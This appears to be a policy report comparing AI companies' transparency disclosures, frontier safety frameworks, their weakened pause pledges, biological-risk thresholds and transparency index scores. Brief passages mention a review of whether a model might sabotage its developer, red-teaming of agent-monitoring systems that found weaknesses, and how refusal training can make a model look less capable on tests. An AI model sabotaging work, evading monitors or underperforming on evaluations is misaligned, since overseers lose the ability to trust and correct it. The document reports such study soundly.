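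Companies also objected that a single scale would ignore differences between their businesses. A firm that builds a customer service tool on another company's model cannot describe how that company chose the training data, so it would look secretive by comparison if both were scored on that question.

Ema and colleagues also raise the problem of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Companies might write their answers to suit the scoring criteria without changing how they manage risk.

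The people who objected to the ranking included those whose companies it would have ranked. Those companies had volunteered for an exercise whose official aims included making organisations easier to compare. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist stronger comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They add that the questionnaire does little for the reputation of a firm with unusually good practices if readers cannot tell it apart from the others.

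Readers could compare companies without an overall score. For instance, a table could show which companies state how long their outside testers worked and which have an independent auditor. A buyer concerned about privacy would look at different columns from a researcher concerned about cyberattacks. The table would still be awkward for companies with many blanks, but they could explain why a question did not apply.

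The strongest argument against ranking companies on the questionnaire in its current form is that nobody has checked the answers, so a score would partly measure how well each company writes. This is a reason to collect answers that are more specific and easier to verify before ranking anyone, but a weaker reason to avoid comparisons altogether.

Ema and colleagues concluded that organisations should get credit for openness when they publish answers, and that judgements about them should take account of each company's circumstances. They left audits to other schemes. The July 2025 slides by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, set out who might deal with false claims. Government agencies and courts would act against deceptive statements, while journalists, academics and civil society groups would help to detect them. This works only if companies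 make claims specific enough to be shown false. An agency could investigate a claim that outside experts test every model before release, but could do little about a claim that a company takes safety seriously.

### What companies gained

Supporters of the questionnaire often point to its effects inside companies. A company normally has to involve its engineers, lawyers and managers to answer the 39 questions about risk, security, incidents and research. Several participants told the OECD that this clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between departments. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cites this feedback as evidence that the exercise has value beyond making companies more transparent.

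The handbook includes accounts from individual companies. Kenta Oono of Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, writes that the company's sales staff now have clear material for explaining its risk management to clients. Rakuten, an online retailer, found that people in different departments had developed a shared vocabulary. SoftBank says participating improved its training on AI ethics and its rules for how staff use generative AI.

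Employees who worked on the answers gave these accounts in a guide meant to encourage others to take part, so they were unlikely to dwell on disappointments. The interviews are somewhat better evidence, because the researchers promised anonymity and many interviewees still mentioned the internal benefits. Some also described difficulties. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to other departments and get their cooperation, and the April deadline fell close to the end of their financial year in March.

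Filling in the form plausibly helps a company that has never written down who deals with an AI incident. Its effect is less clear at a company like Microsoft, which drew on existing policies and reports, although Microsoft says its teams worked together more closely as a result. Any direct benefit goes to the company, and while people outside can gain if it then manages its risks better, they have little means of knowing whether it has.

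Comparing a company's answers from one year to the next could show whether it had reported progress. For example, a company might write "not yet implemented" in 2025 and describe a working system in 2026. But the handbook reports that the OECD's site showed only the latest version of each organisation's answers. NTT, a Japanese telecommunications group, had already filed an update by September 2025. Ema and colleagues proposed that the OECD keep old versions and add a field for organisations to state what had changed.

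### Version 2.0

The OECD tested a revised questionnaire in spring 2026 with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May. The OECD (2026) describes the new form as simpler and more structured, with small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also takes account of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, and lets organisations refer to tools listed in an OECD catalogue.

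Separating the questions by role addresses one of the most common complaints from the first round. TELUS Digital, for example, had marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. In its contribution to the handbook, Microsoft had suggested separate modules for different roles. Separate questions should also make comparisons fairer, because readers can compare one developer with another without wondering why a deployer left much of the form blank.

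When it announced the launch, the OECD (2026) said participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices", a more confident claim than its own assessment of the previous round. Bogen and colleagues had recommended including more figures in the answers and recording which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, but the announced changes include neither. Without these, two developers' answers may be easier to compare but just as general as before.

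More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had answered before, and Cohere and Mistral AI, which had not. Many French organisations joined, including the consultancy Capgemini and the advertising company Criteo. The published list does not include Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Their absence does not mean they refused, since organisations can file at any time. But Anthropic and Google published their first answers in April 2025, so under the OECD's yearly rule they were due to renew them before the new version was ready.

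Making a pledge also takes less work than giving 39 answers to the questionnaire did. As of early September 2026, the OECD had published only the first-round total of 25 organisations and had not announced how many had reported under version 2.0. Its next review, which it still described as forthcoming, will include answers that arrived by 1 September. The OECD published its first analysis a little over five months after the first deadline. At that pace, the next one would appear in February 2027.

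## Did the Seoul signatories publish safety frameworks and follow them?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published a safety framework for severe risks. Only a few of the twelve have reported in any detail on how they apply their frameworks. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

### Twenty signatories, twelve frameworks

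Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed safety policies when they signed in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Most of the other signatories had to write theirs from scratch.

An early version of METR's list of frameworks dates from the weeks after Nvidia signed on 7 February 2025. It includes documents from eight more companies: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. These companies therefore met the deadline of the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February, or missed it by a few weeks at most. Nvidia had followed by March, when METR (2025) analysed its framework.

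xAI is the awkward case, because METR marked its document as a draft. The final version bears the date 20 August 2025, the same day that xAI published its late model card for Grok 4. The Seoul text doesn't say whether a draft counts, but the draft turned out to be stricter than the final version in one respect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds and that the company removed them from the final version. Grok 4, which came out between the two, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its cyber capabilities.

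xAI broke no rule in force at the time, since it had not finished the framework. Still, it took away a warning line after one of its models had crossed it. xAI did keep some numerical limits, on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These apply to the risk that remains after the company has added safeguards.

The table gives the position of all twenty signatories.

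| Company | Document | First published | Latest version or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Before the Seoul summit | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Published |
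| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | Published |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Published |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Published |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Published |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Published |
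| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Published |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft by March 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of its AI governance practices | – | No framework for severe risks |
| Samsung Electronics | Safety framework for AI on its devices | – | No framework for severe risks |
| 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None | – | No framework |

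METR does not count the IBM and Samsung documents as published frameworks. The main point of the Seoul promise was for companies to say which dangers would make them stop, and explaining how they review ordinary AI products does not do that.

Nationality explains part of the pattern. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere from Canada, Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates). None of the three Chinese signatories has published one, possibly because Chinese developers answer mainly to regulators at home. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave its expert graders a summary of Chinese rules to take into account. The graders were still unimpressed by Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and one described its reliance on government guidance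 as "complete passivity". Zhipu's chief executive has signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so the company's silence about severe risks does not seem to come from disbelief in them.

The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of the most advanced models. That is a legitimate view, but Mistral signed a promise to publish a safety framework, and that promise did not depend on sharing others' concerns about those risks.

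### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an update of its earlier comparison, is the most useful guide to the twelve documents. METR counted how many of the frameworks include each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for the files that hold the trained model | 11 | Naver |
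| Safeguards when the model is in use | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | – |

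Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's contains four.

METR found no capability thresholds in three of the frameworks, which matters more than some other gaps because thresholds are the core of the Seoul promise. Nvidia has a partial defence, because the Seoul text allows thresholds based on other factors and Nvidia sorts its models into risk categories by capability, intended use and degree of autonomy. Cohere's framework is further from the Seoul text, as it concentrates on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory decisions and insecure code. Cohere left out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk of models copying themselves, on the grounds that research into them is immature. That reasoning is open to dispute, but most of the companies did not explain their omissions.

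The Seoul promise to halt covers development as well as release, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight frameworks. Amazon and xAI say when they would hold back a release, but that does not prevent someone from stealing the model before release or the model from causing harm inside the company.

The missing test schedules are a more practical problem. If a company tests a model once, finds that it cannot help with a cyberattack, and then keeps training it for six months, a framework with no schedule does not require the company to test it again.

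METR's counts show only that an element is present. Microsoft, for example, rates a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as low, medium, high or critical. A model can reach "high" by giving "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person trying to develop and deliver a known threat, and Microsoft has considerable discretion in interpreting "meaningful". METR also has a stake in the subject, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and offers to help companies write them. It does not rate the documents and says that listing them is not an endorsement.

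The counts date from December 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks, including their conditions for halting.

### How outsiders graded them

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, wrote the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

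One criterion is whether the company defines how much risk it is willing to accept. xAI's definition covers any "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" that an attack would kill over a hundred people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. This quantifies the harm but not its likelihood, since a non-trivial risk could be one in a hundred or one in a million. All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting limits of this kind.

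The table shows the overall scores, the number of METR's elements in each framework, and the grade that the Future of Life Institute's panel gave for safety frameworks in July 2026.

| Company | METR's elements, out of 9 | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
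| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | – |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | – |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | – |

A score of 34% is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard. They compared a practice that is a few years old with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. The more informative figure is 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion. That is three times the median of 18%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another, without waiting for new research.

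The gap between best and typical practice is widest in governance. Only Anthropic describes in detail a senior official responsible for AI risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Both arrangements are familiar in banks, and a company can appoint such an official before it knows how dangerous its next model will be.

Stelling and colleagues note that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could therefore score well for clear thresholds that it had set far too high, while a company with strict internal practices and a vague document would score badly. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. They published a quotation and their reasoning for every score so that others could check the scores.

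In July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson objected to an earlier round of the ratings, telling TIME that the reports did not account for all of the company's safety efforts. The reports did leave some out, because SaferAI's researchers had decided to grade only frameworks. They reasoned that frameworks are formal commitments about the future, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. Grading only frameworks makes sense for judging the Seoul promise, which is about a published framework.

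The objection applies more strongly to comparisons over time. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, whose score had been twice Meta's in October 2024. But SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all of the companies' public documents, including system cards and research. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research, so part of its fall is probably due to the change in method. A third rating, by the website AI Lab Watch, covers research output and model reports as well as frameworks, and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

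The Future of Life Institute's index is broader still, covering six areas, of which safety frameworks are one. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies. They could weight the 37 indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, the overall scores in July 2026 were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI, 2.01 for Google DeepMind, 1.32 for Meta and 0.88 for Zhipu, while xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) failed. A year earlier, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic's score was almost the same, but xAI had scored 1.23, well ahead of Meta.

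The two gradings agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks, but they aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety framework part of its index, though its own experts decided the grades. Some of the institute's other indicators are also debatable, such as the credit companies get for answering its survey and for endorsing the statement against superintelligence. These count towards information sharing, so they affect a company's overall score but not its grade for safety frameworks.

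Zhipu promised in Seoul to write a safety framework but did not have one. It still received a D- for safety frameworks, just below the D that xAI received for a thin one. The panel gave Zhipu some credit for signing the Seoul text and for having a dedicated safety team.

### Reports on how companies use their frameworks

In paragraph VII of the Seoul text, signatories also promised to tell the public how they carry out their commitments. Publishing a safety framework can't fulfill this promise, because a company writes the framework before it knows what its tests will find.

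The most direct attempt to answer this question is OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a seven-page document published ahead of the Paris summit. OpenAI explained that it scored each model for risk before and after adding safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. A staff Safety Advisory Group advised the company's leaders, and a board committee could delay a release.

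OpenAI also noted that it had published six system cards since signing its voluntary commitments and that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested its o1 models. These facts are useful because readers can check them. OpenAI listed the GPT-4o system card with its date, August 2024, but did not mention that people had been using the model since May.

The update described OpenAI's rules but included very little about what happened when the company applied them. OpenAI explained its scoring system without giving any model's score. It did not say whether the board committee had ever delayed a release, how close any model had come to a threshold, or how many people worked on the tests. It devoted a page to public-benefit projects, including a clean energy hackathon and educational materials for families.

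Some of the missing information is in the model reports. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its o1-preview model reached "medium" risk because it could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats. It later reported that an early version of its deep research tool, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with such threats. These disclosures come closest to what paragraph VII seems to ask for, but readers have to collect them from separate documents, and there are none for models without a report.

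In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked the companies how far they had put their frameworks into practice.

| Company | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | In progress | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | Not clear | In progress |
| Meta | Not clear | Substantially implemented |
| xAI | Substantially implemented | In progress |

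"Substantially implemented" means that most of the policies, processes and technical safeguards in the framework are fully working. The November entries, from the Future of Life Institute (2025), and the June entries rest partly on the companies' own unaudited answers. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, so its move backwards may reflect the institute's own reading of the evidence. OpenAI's entry is perhaps the most informative, because the company adopted its framework in December 2023 and two and a half years later still did not claim to have put most of it into effect.

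The institute's survey also reported that OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so successfully, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what they had shared.

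Anthropic has gone furthest towards regular reporting. In February 2026 it published a Risk Report on the dangers its models currently pose, and let an outside organization, METR, review the section on the risk that AI systems will automate AI research. In March METR also reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. That month a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

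The last exercise is more useful than much written reassurance, because a company learns most about its safeguards from someone trying to defeat them. But METR examined only one section of the Risk Report and some of the monitoring systems. The Future of Life Institute's panel complained that Anthropic still had no independent audit of its safety evaluations.

None of this shows whether a framework has changed a company's decisions. The closest thing to a test came in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the general public. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Withholding Mythos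 is the kind of decision a safety framework should produce, but it is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic's framework led to it or whether the company would have been just as cautious without one.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The Seoul signatories accepted that their frameworks would change and promised to explain the changes publicly. Anthropic has had the most occasions to keep this promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026.

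In May 2025, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed a commitment to protect against insider threats by the time it released models of that calibre. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, told TIME this was "very bad process". The Seoul text doesn't require advance notice of such changes, but a safety requirement offers little protection if a company can relax it just before having to meet it.

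The larger change came with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to provide matching safeguards or pause. The new version removed the firm pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments are more modest. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and to explore the risk of sabotage by AI systems and share more about it.

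The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while less careful competitors continue, the most dangerous models will still appear, and the careful company will have less influence over them. Anthropic and OpenAI later publicly took a similar position when they endorsed the option of a pause if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Separating the two lists also has some merit because it shows readers where Anthropic believes its own safeguards fall short of what the danger requires, which few companies would put in writing.

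Critics saw Anthropic's decision as a retreat. Transformer headed its article "The end of voluntary pauses". One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. The main worry is that if every developer will stop only when it is comfortably ahead or when the others stop too, none will stop first. The institute observed that the industry-wide pause the companies say they would support has the same weakness, because they have not defined what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

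The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to halt, which contains no exception for a company with strong rivals. Anthropic could reply that signatories set their own thresholds, and that a model adds little risk if a competitor's equally dangerous model is already available, but then the least careful developer would set the limit for everyone.

Anthropic did more than the minimum to explain the change. It published the policy under a new version number, and the replacement of a rule with a condition was clear enough that journalists reported it at once. In return, the new policy commits Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and let outsiders review them. People outside the company may get more regular information from these reports than from a pledge that would have been tested only in a crisis, but they can no longer say in advance what Anthropic will do.

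Anthropic's policy has become hard to track. Four further versions followed within months. The institute's graders used version 3.2, dated 29 April, although the institute accepted evidence until 3 June and METR lists version 3.3 as a May release. Since December 2025 Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, with its own thresholds, for the laws that now cover some of the same subjects. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should publish a log of changes with the reason for each, because otherwise outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakening.

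### Revisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its Paris update, OpenAI wrote that a new version of its Preparedness Framework was coming later in 2025, with "refinements" to its thresholds and safeguards. That description gave little indication of the changes that followed in April. The Paris update had named persuasion as a risk the framework covered, but Version 2 tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that was dangerously good at political manipulation would therefore no longer trigger the safeguards that depend on these categories.

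OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if other developers release risky systems. The change must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than those of the other developers. These conditions make the provision more careful than a simple exemption for competition, and the second creates a new duty to disclose with a clear trigger. However, OpenAI's leaders would judge whether the other two conditions hold, and they can also overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

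Google DeepMind broadened its framework. Version 3.0, which METR analysed in December 2025, already covered harmful manipulation and models that resist human control, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. The framework also has early-warning markers, meant to alert the company before a model reaches a serious threshold. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that, over the same series of revisions, the company effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions.

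Meta made much the same exchange when it replaced its framework in April 2026. The first version covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and in it Meta said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The new version also covers loss of control, with two stages of testing, and Meta promises to report on how well its models keep to their intended behaviour. The institute's panel credited Meta for the detail but criticised it for weakening its commitment to pause development.

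## Can an outsider compare the disclosures and check them?

Meta and Google publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders noticed that both had loosened their promises to pause. Working out whether a particular model is dangerous is harder, because a reader has to find the definition of the danger in the company's safety framework and the tests in its model report, then connect the two.

Help with making biological weapons is a good test case for comparing the disclosures. The White House named it as an area for testing, nearly all the published frameworks cover it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each set a threshold for it. But the three thresholds describe different dangers, so a model might cross one company's threshold and not another's.

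### Three thresholds

The table compares the definitions that METR collected in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. "Uplift" is the industry's word for how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High | CBRN-3 | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Framework | Version 2 | Version 2.2, replaced in February 2026 | Version 3.0, revised in April 2026 |
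| Weapons | Biological and chemical | All four CBRN types | All four CBRN types |
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model makes possible | Creating a known threat | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
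| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the definition | No generative AI |

A hypothetical model could let a science graduate with very little money make a known biological agent but give no help with using it as a weapon. This model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating the threat, but probably not Anthropic's, which also covers deployment. Whether it would cross Google's depends on how much extra harm to expect, which would be small if nobody could use the agent.

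The companies' baselines also differ. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Under either baseline, help that older chatbots already gave counts towards the threshold. Anthropic's one-sentence definition does not include a baseline, so readers have to look for one elsewhere in the policy. A company would find less uplift if it compared its new model with the chatbots people already use.

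None of the three definitions contains a number. They use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and a company has to decide what test result would count as any of these.

### OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how one company gets from written terms to a decision. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and rated it High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. It based the rating partly on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, because it thinks hands-on skill is one of the main things a novice lacks.

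| Test | Who set the baseline | Baseline | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, 60 questions | Consensus of experts | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

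For the know-how test, the baseline is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. For the other three tests, it is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts exceeded. A reader with no scientific training can therefore see that Astra did better than most virologists on the virology questions.

The last column accounts for refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain biology questions, and a refusal earns no marks, so the ordinary score can understate what the model knows. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper bound by treating every refusal as a correct answer. On that basis it counts three of the four tests as above the baseline instead of two, because Astra passes the know-how test only if its refusals count as correct.

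OpenAI's threshold concerns whether a novice could create a biological threat with the model's help, but these figures only show whether the model answers questions as well as experts do. OpenAI therefore used its judgement to rate Astra High. It calls the rating precautionary and says that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help could still change the conclusion. A reader can see the rating but could not have worked it out from the scores alone.

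OpenAI has since provided an unusually clear illustration of how much refusals matter. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Rosalind has the same weights as Astra (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and no extra training, but it refuses fewer questions. On what appears to be the same know-how test, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists as "Biorisk knowledge", the results were:

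| Model | Questions refused | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

The two models share their weights, so we can probably learn little about what they know from the 15-point gap in their ordinary scores. A company that published only the ordinary score could make a model look less capable by training it to refuse more. The adjusted scores are closer together, but Astra's are higher, probably because the adjustment gives it credit for questions it refused and would have got wrong.

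Other test conditions also affect scores. OpenAI first reported that Astra scored 61.6% on a separate biology test run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI lowered the figure to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web during the original test and the models it was compared with had not. The change is small, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, but a reader could not have found the mistake without knowing the settings for every model.

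Comparing OpenAI's models over time will also get harder. OpenAI believes models now score so well on two of its four High tests that those tests may no longer be informative, and it is considering retiring them. It has already retired two of its three tests for the Critical threshold and added three new ones. Astra scored below the threshold on each of the four tests in the new set, but OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds again. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate headings for the High and Critical biological tests.

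### Anthropic's tests and the questionnaire

Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a partly different way. METR reports that the company ran trials of how much the model helped novices and measured the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Trials with people match what the thresholds describe more closely than exam scores do. But their results depend on who the novices are, how long they have and what they have to do, so two companies could easily get different results for the same model.

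Even where tests overlap, the scores may not be comparable. OpenAI took its questions on published procedures from ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, but changed them from multiple-choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. Its score of 41% is therefore not directly comparable with another company's multiple-choice score.

The OECD questionnaire doesn't help, because its questions about risk and reporting do not mention biological weapons. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it monitors and evaluates its models for the risk of helping with chemical and biological attacks. It gives no scores in its answers on risk, security, reporting or governance, and refers readers to its system cards. Anthropic answered the question on how it classifies risks by referring to its own website. The Brookings assessment found that the 24 organisations,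 including Google, rarely gave figures such as test scores.

OpenAI also filed its answers in April 2025, so the newest models it mentions are ones like GPT-4.5. The form is far out of date for anyone trying to learn about Astra.

| | Safety frameworks | Questionnaire answers | Model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the companies answer the same question? | No. They differ on who gets help, with which weapons and to do what | Yes, but none of the questions is about biological weapons | No. OpenAI compared Astra with experts, while Anthropic also tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices |
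| Do they use the same tests under the same conditions? | The thresholds are in words, not test scores | The OECD requires no tests | No. OpenAI and Anthropic drew on some of the same questions in different formats |
| Do they give numbers with a baseline? | No | Rarely any numbers, and no biological scores from OpenAI | OpenAI does, using experts |
| Can a reader see whether a model crossed a threshold? | Not from the framework alone | No | OpenAI states its judgement, and its scores partly support it |

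Google's threshold is the clearest example of the problem in the last row. Google defines the threshold by expected harm, so a score on any of these tests would not be enough to show whether a Google model had crossed it. Google would also have to estimate how many people might try to misuse the model, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do.

### A wider measure of openness

OpenAI discloses more about biological risk than about some other subjects. The broadest regular measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies build products on, such as those from OpenAI and Google. Bommasani and colleagues used the index's original 100 items to measure how much the White House and Hiroshima texts require, and found that they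 require little.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100. They used 34 indicators on how a company built its main model, including its data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. They asked 23 companies to report on their practices. For six of the 13 they scored, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, they collected the information themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

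| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers found | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six | 40 | 95 |

Part of companies' apparent rise in openness in 2024, and of the fall that followed, comes from changes in method. In 2024, companies could earn points by telling the researchers things they had never published, and on average each released new information on 16.6 indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025, so the averages of 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 are based on different lists.

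Individual cases provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the three highest scorers. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The new list alone seems unlikely to explain so large a drop, since Amazon lost only two points and Google six. OpenAI lost 14 points and Mistral 37.

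Wan and colleagues found that scores averaged 78 for IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, and 15 for Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in between. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose far more about how they build their models, which fits the idea that paying customers ask for this information.

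IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet it has no framework for severe risks even though it signed the Seoul commitments. The total is therefore limited evidence of how a company handles dangers such as biological weapons. The index covers everything from water use to government contracts, and most of its indicators have little to do with catastrophic risks. Scores also partly reflect the effort put into reporting, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better.

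One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. He had no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

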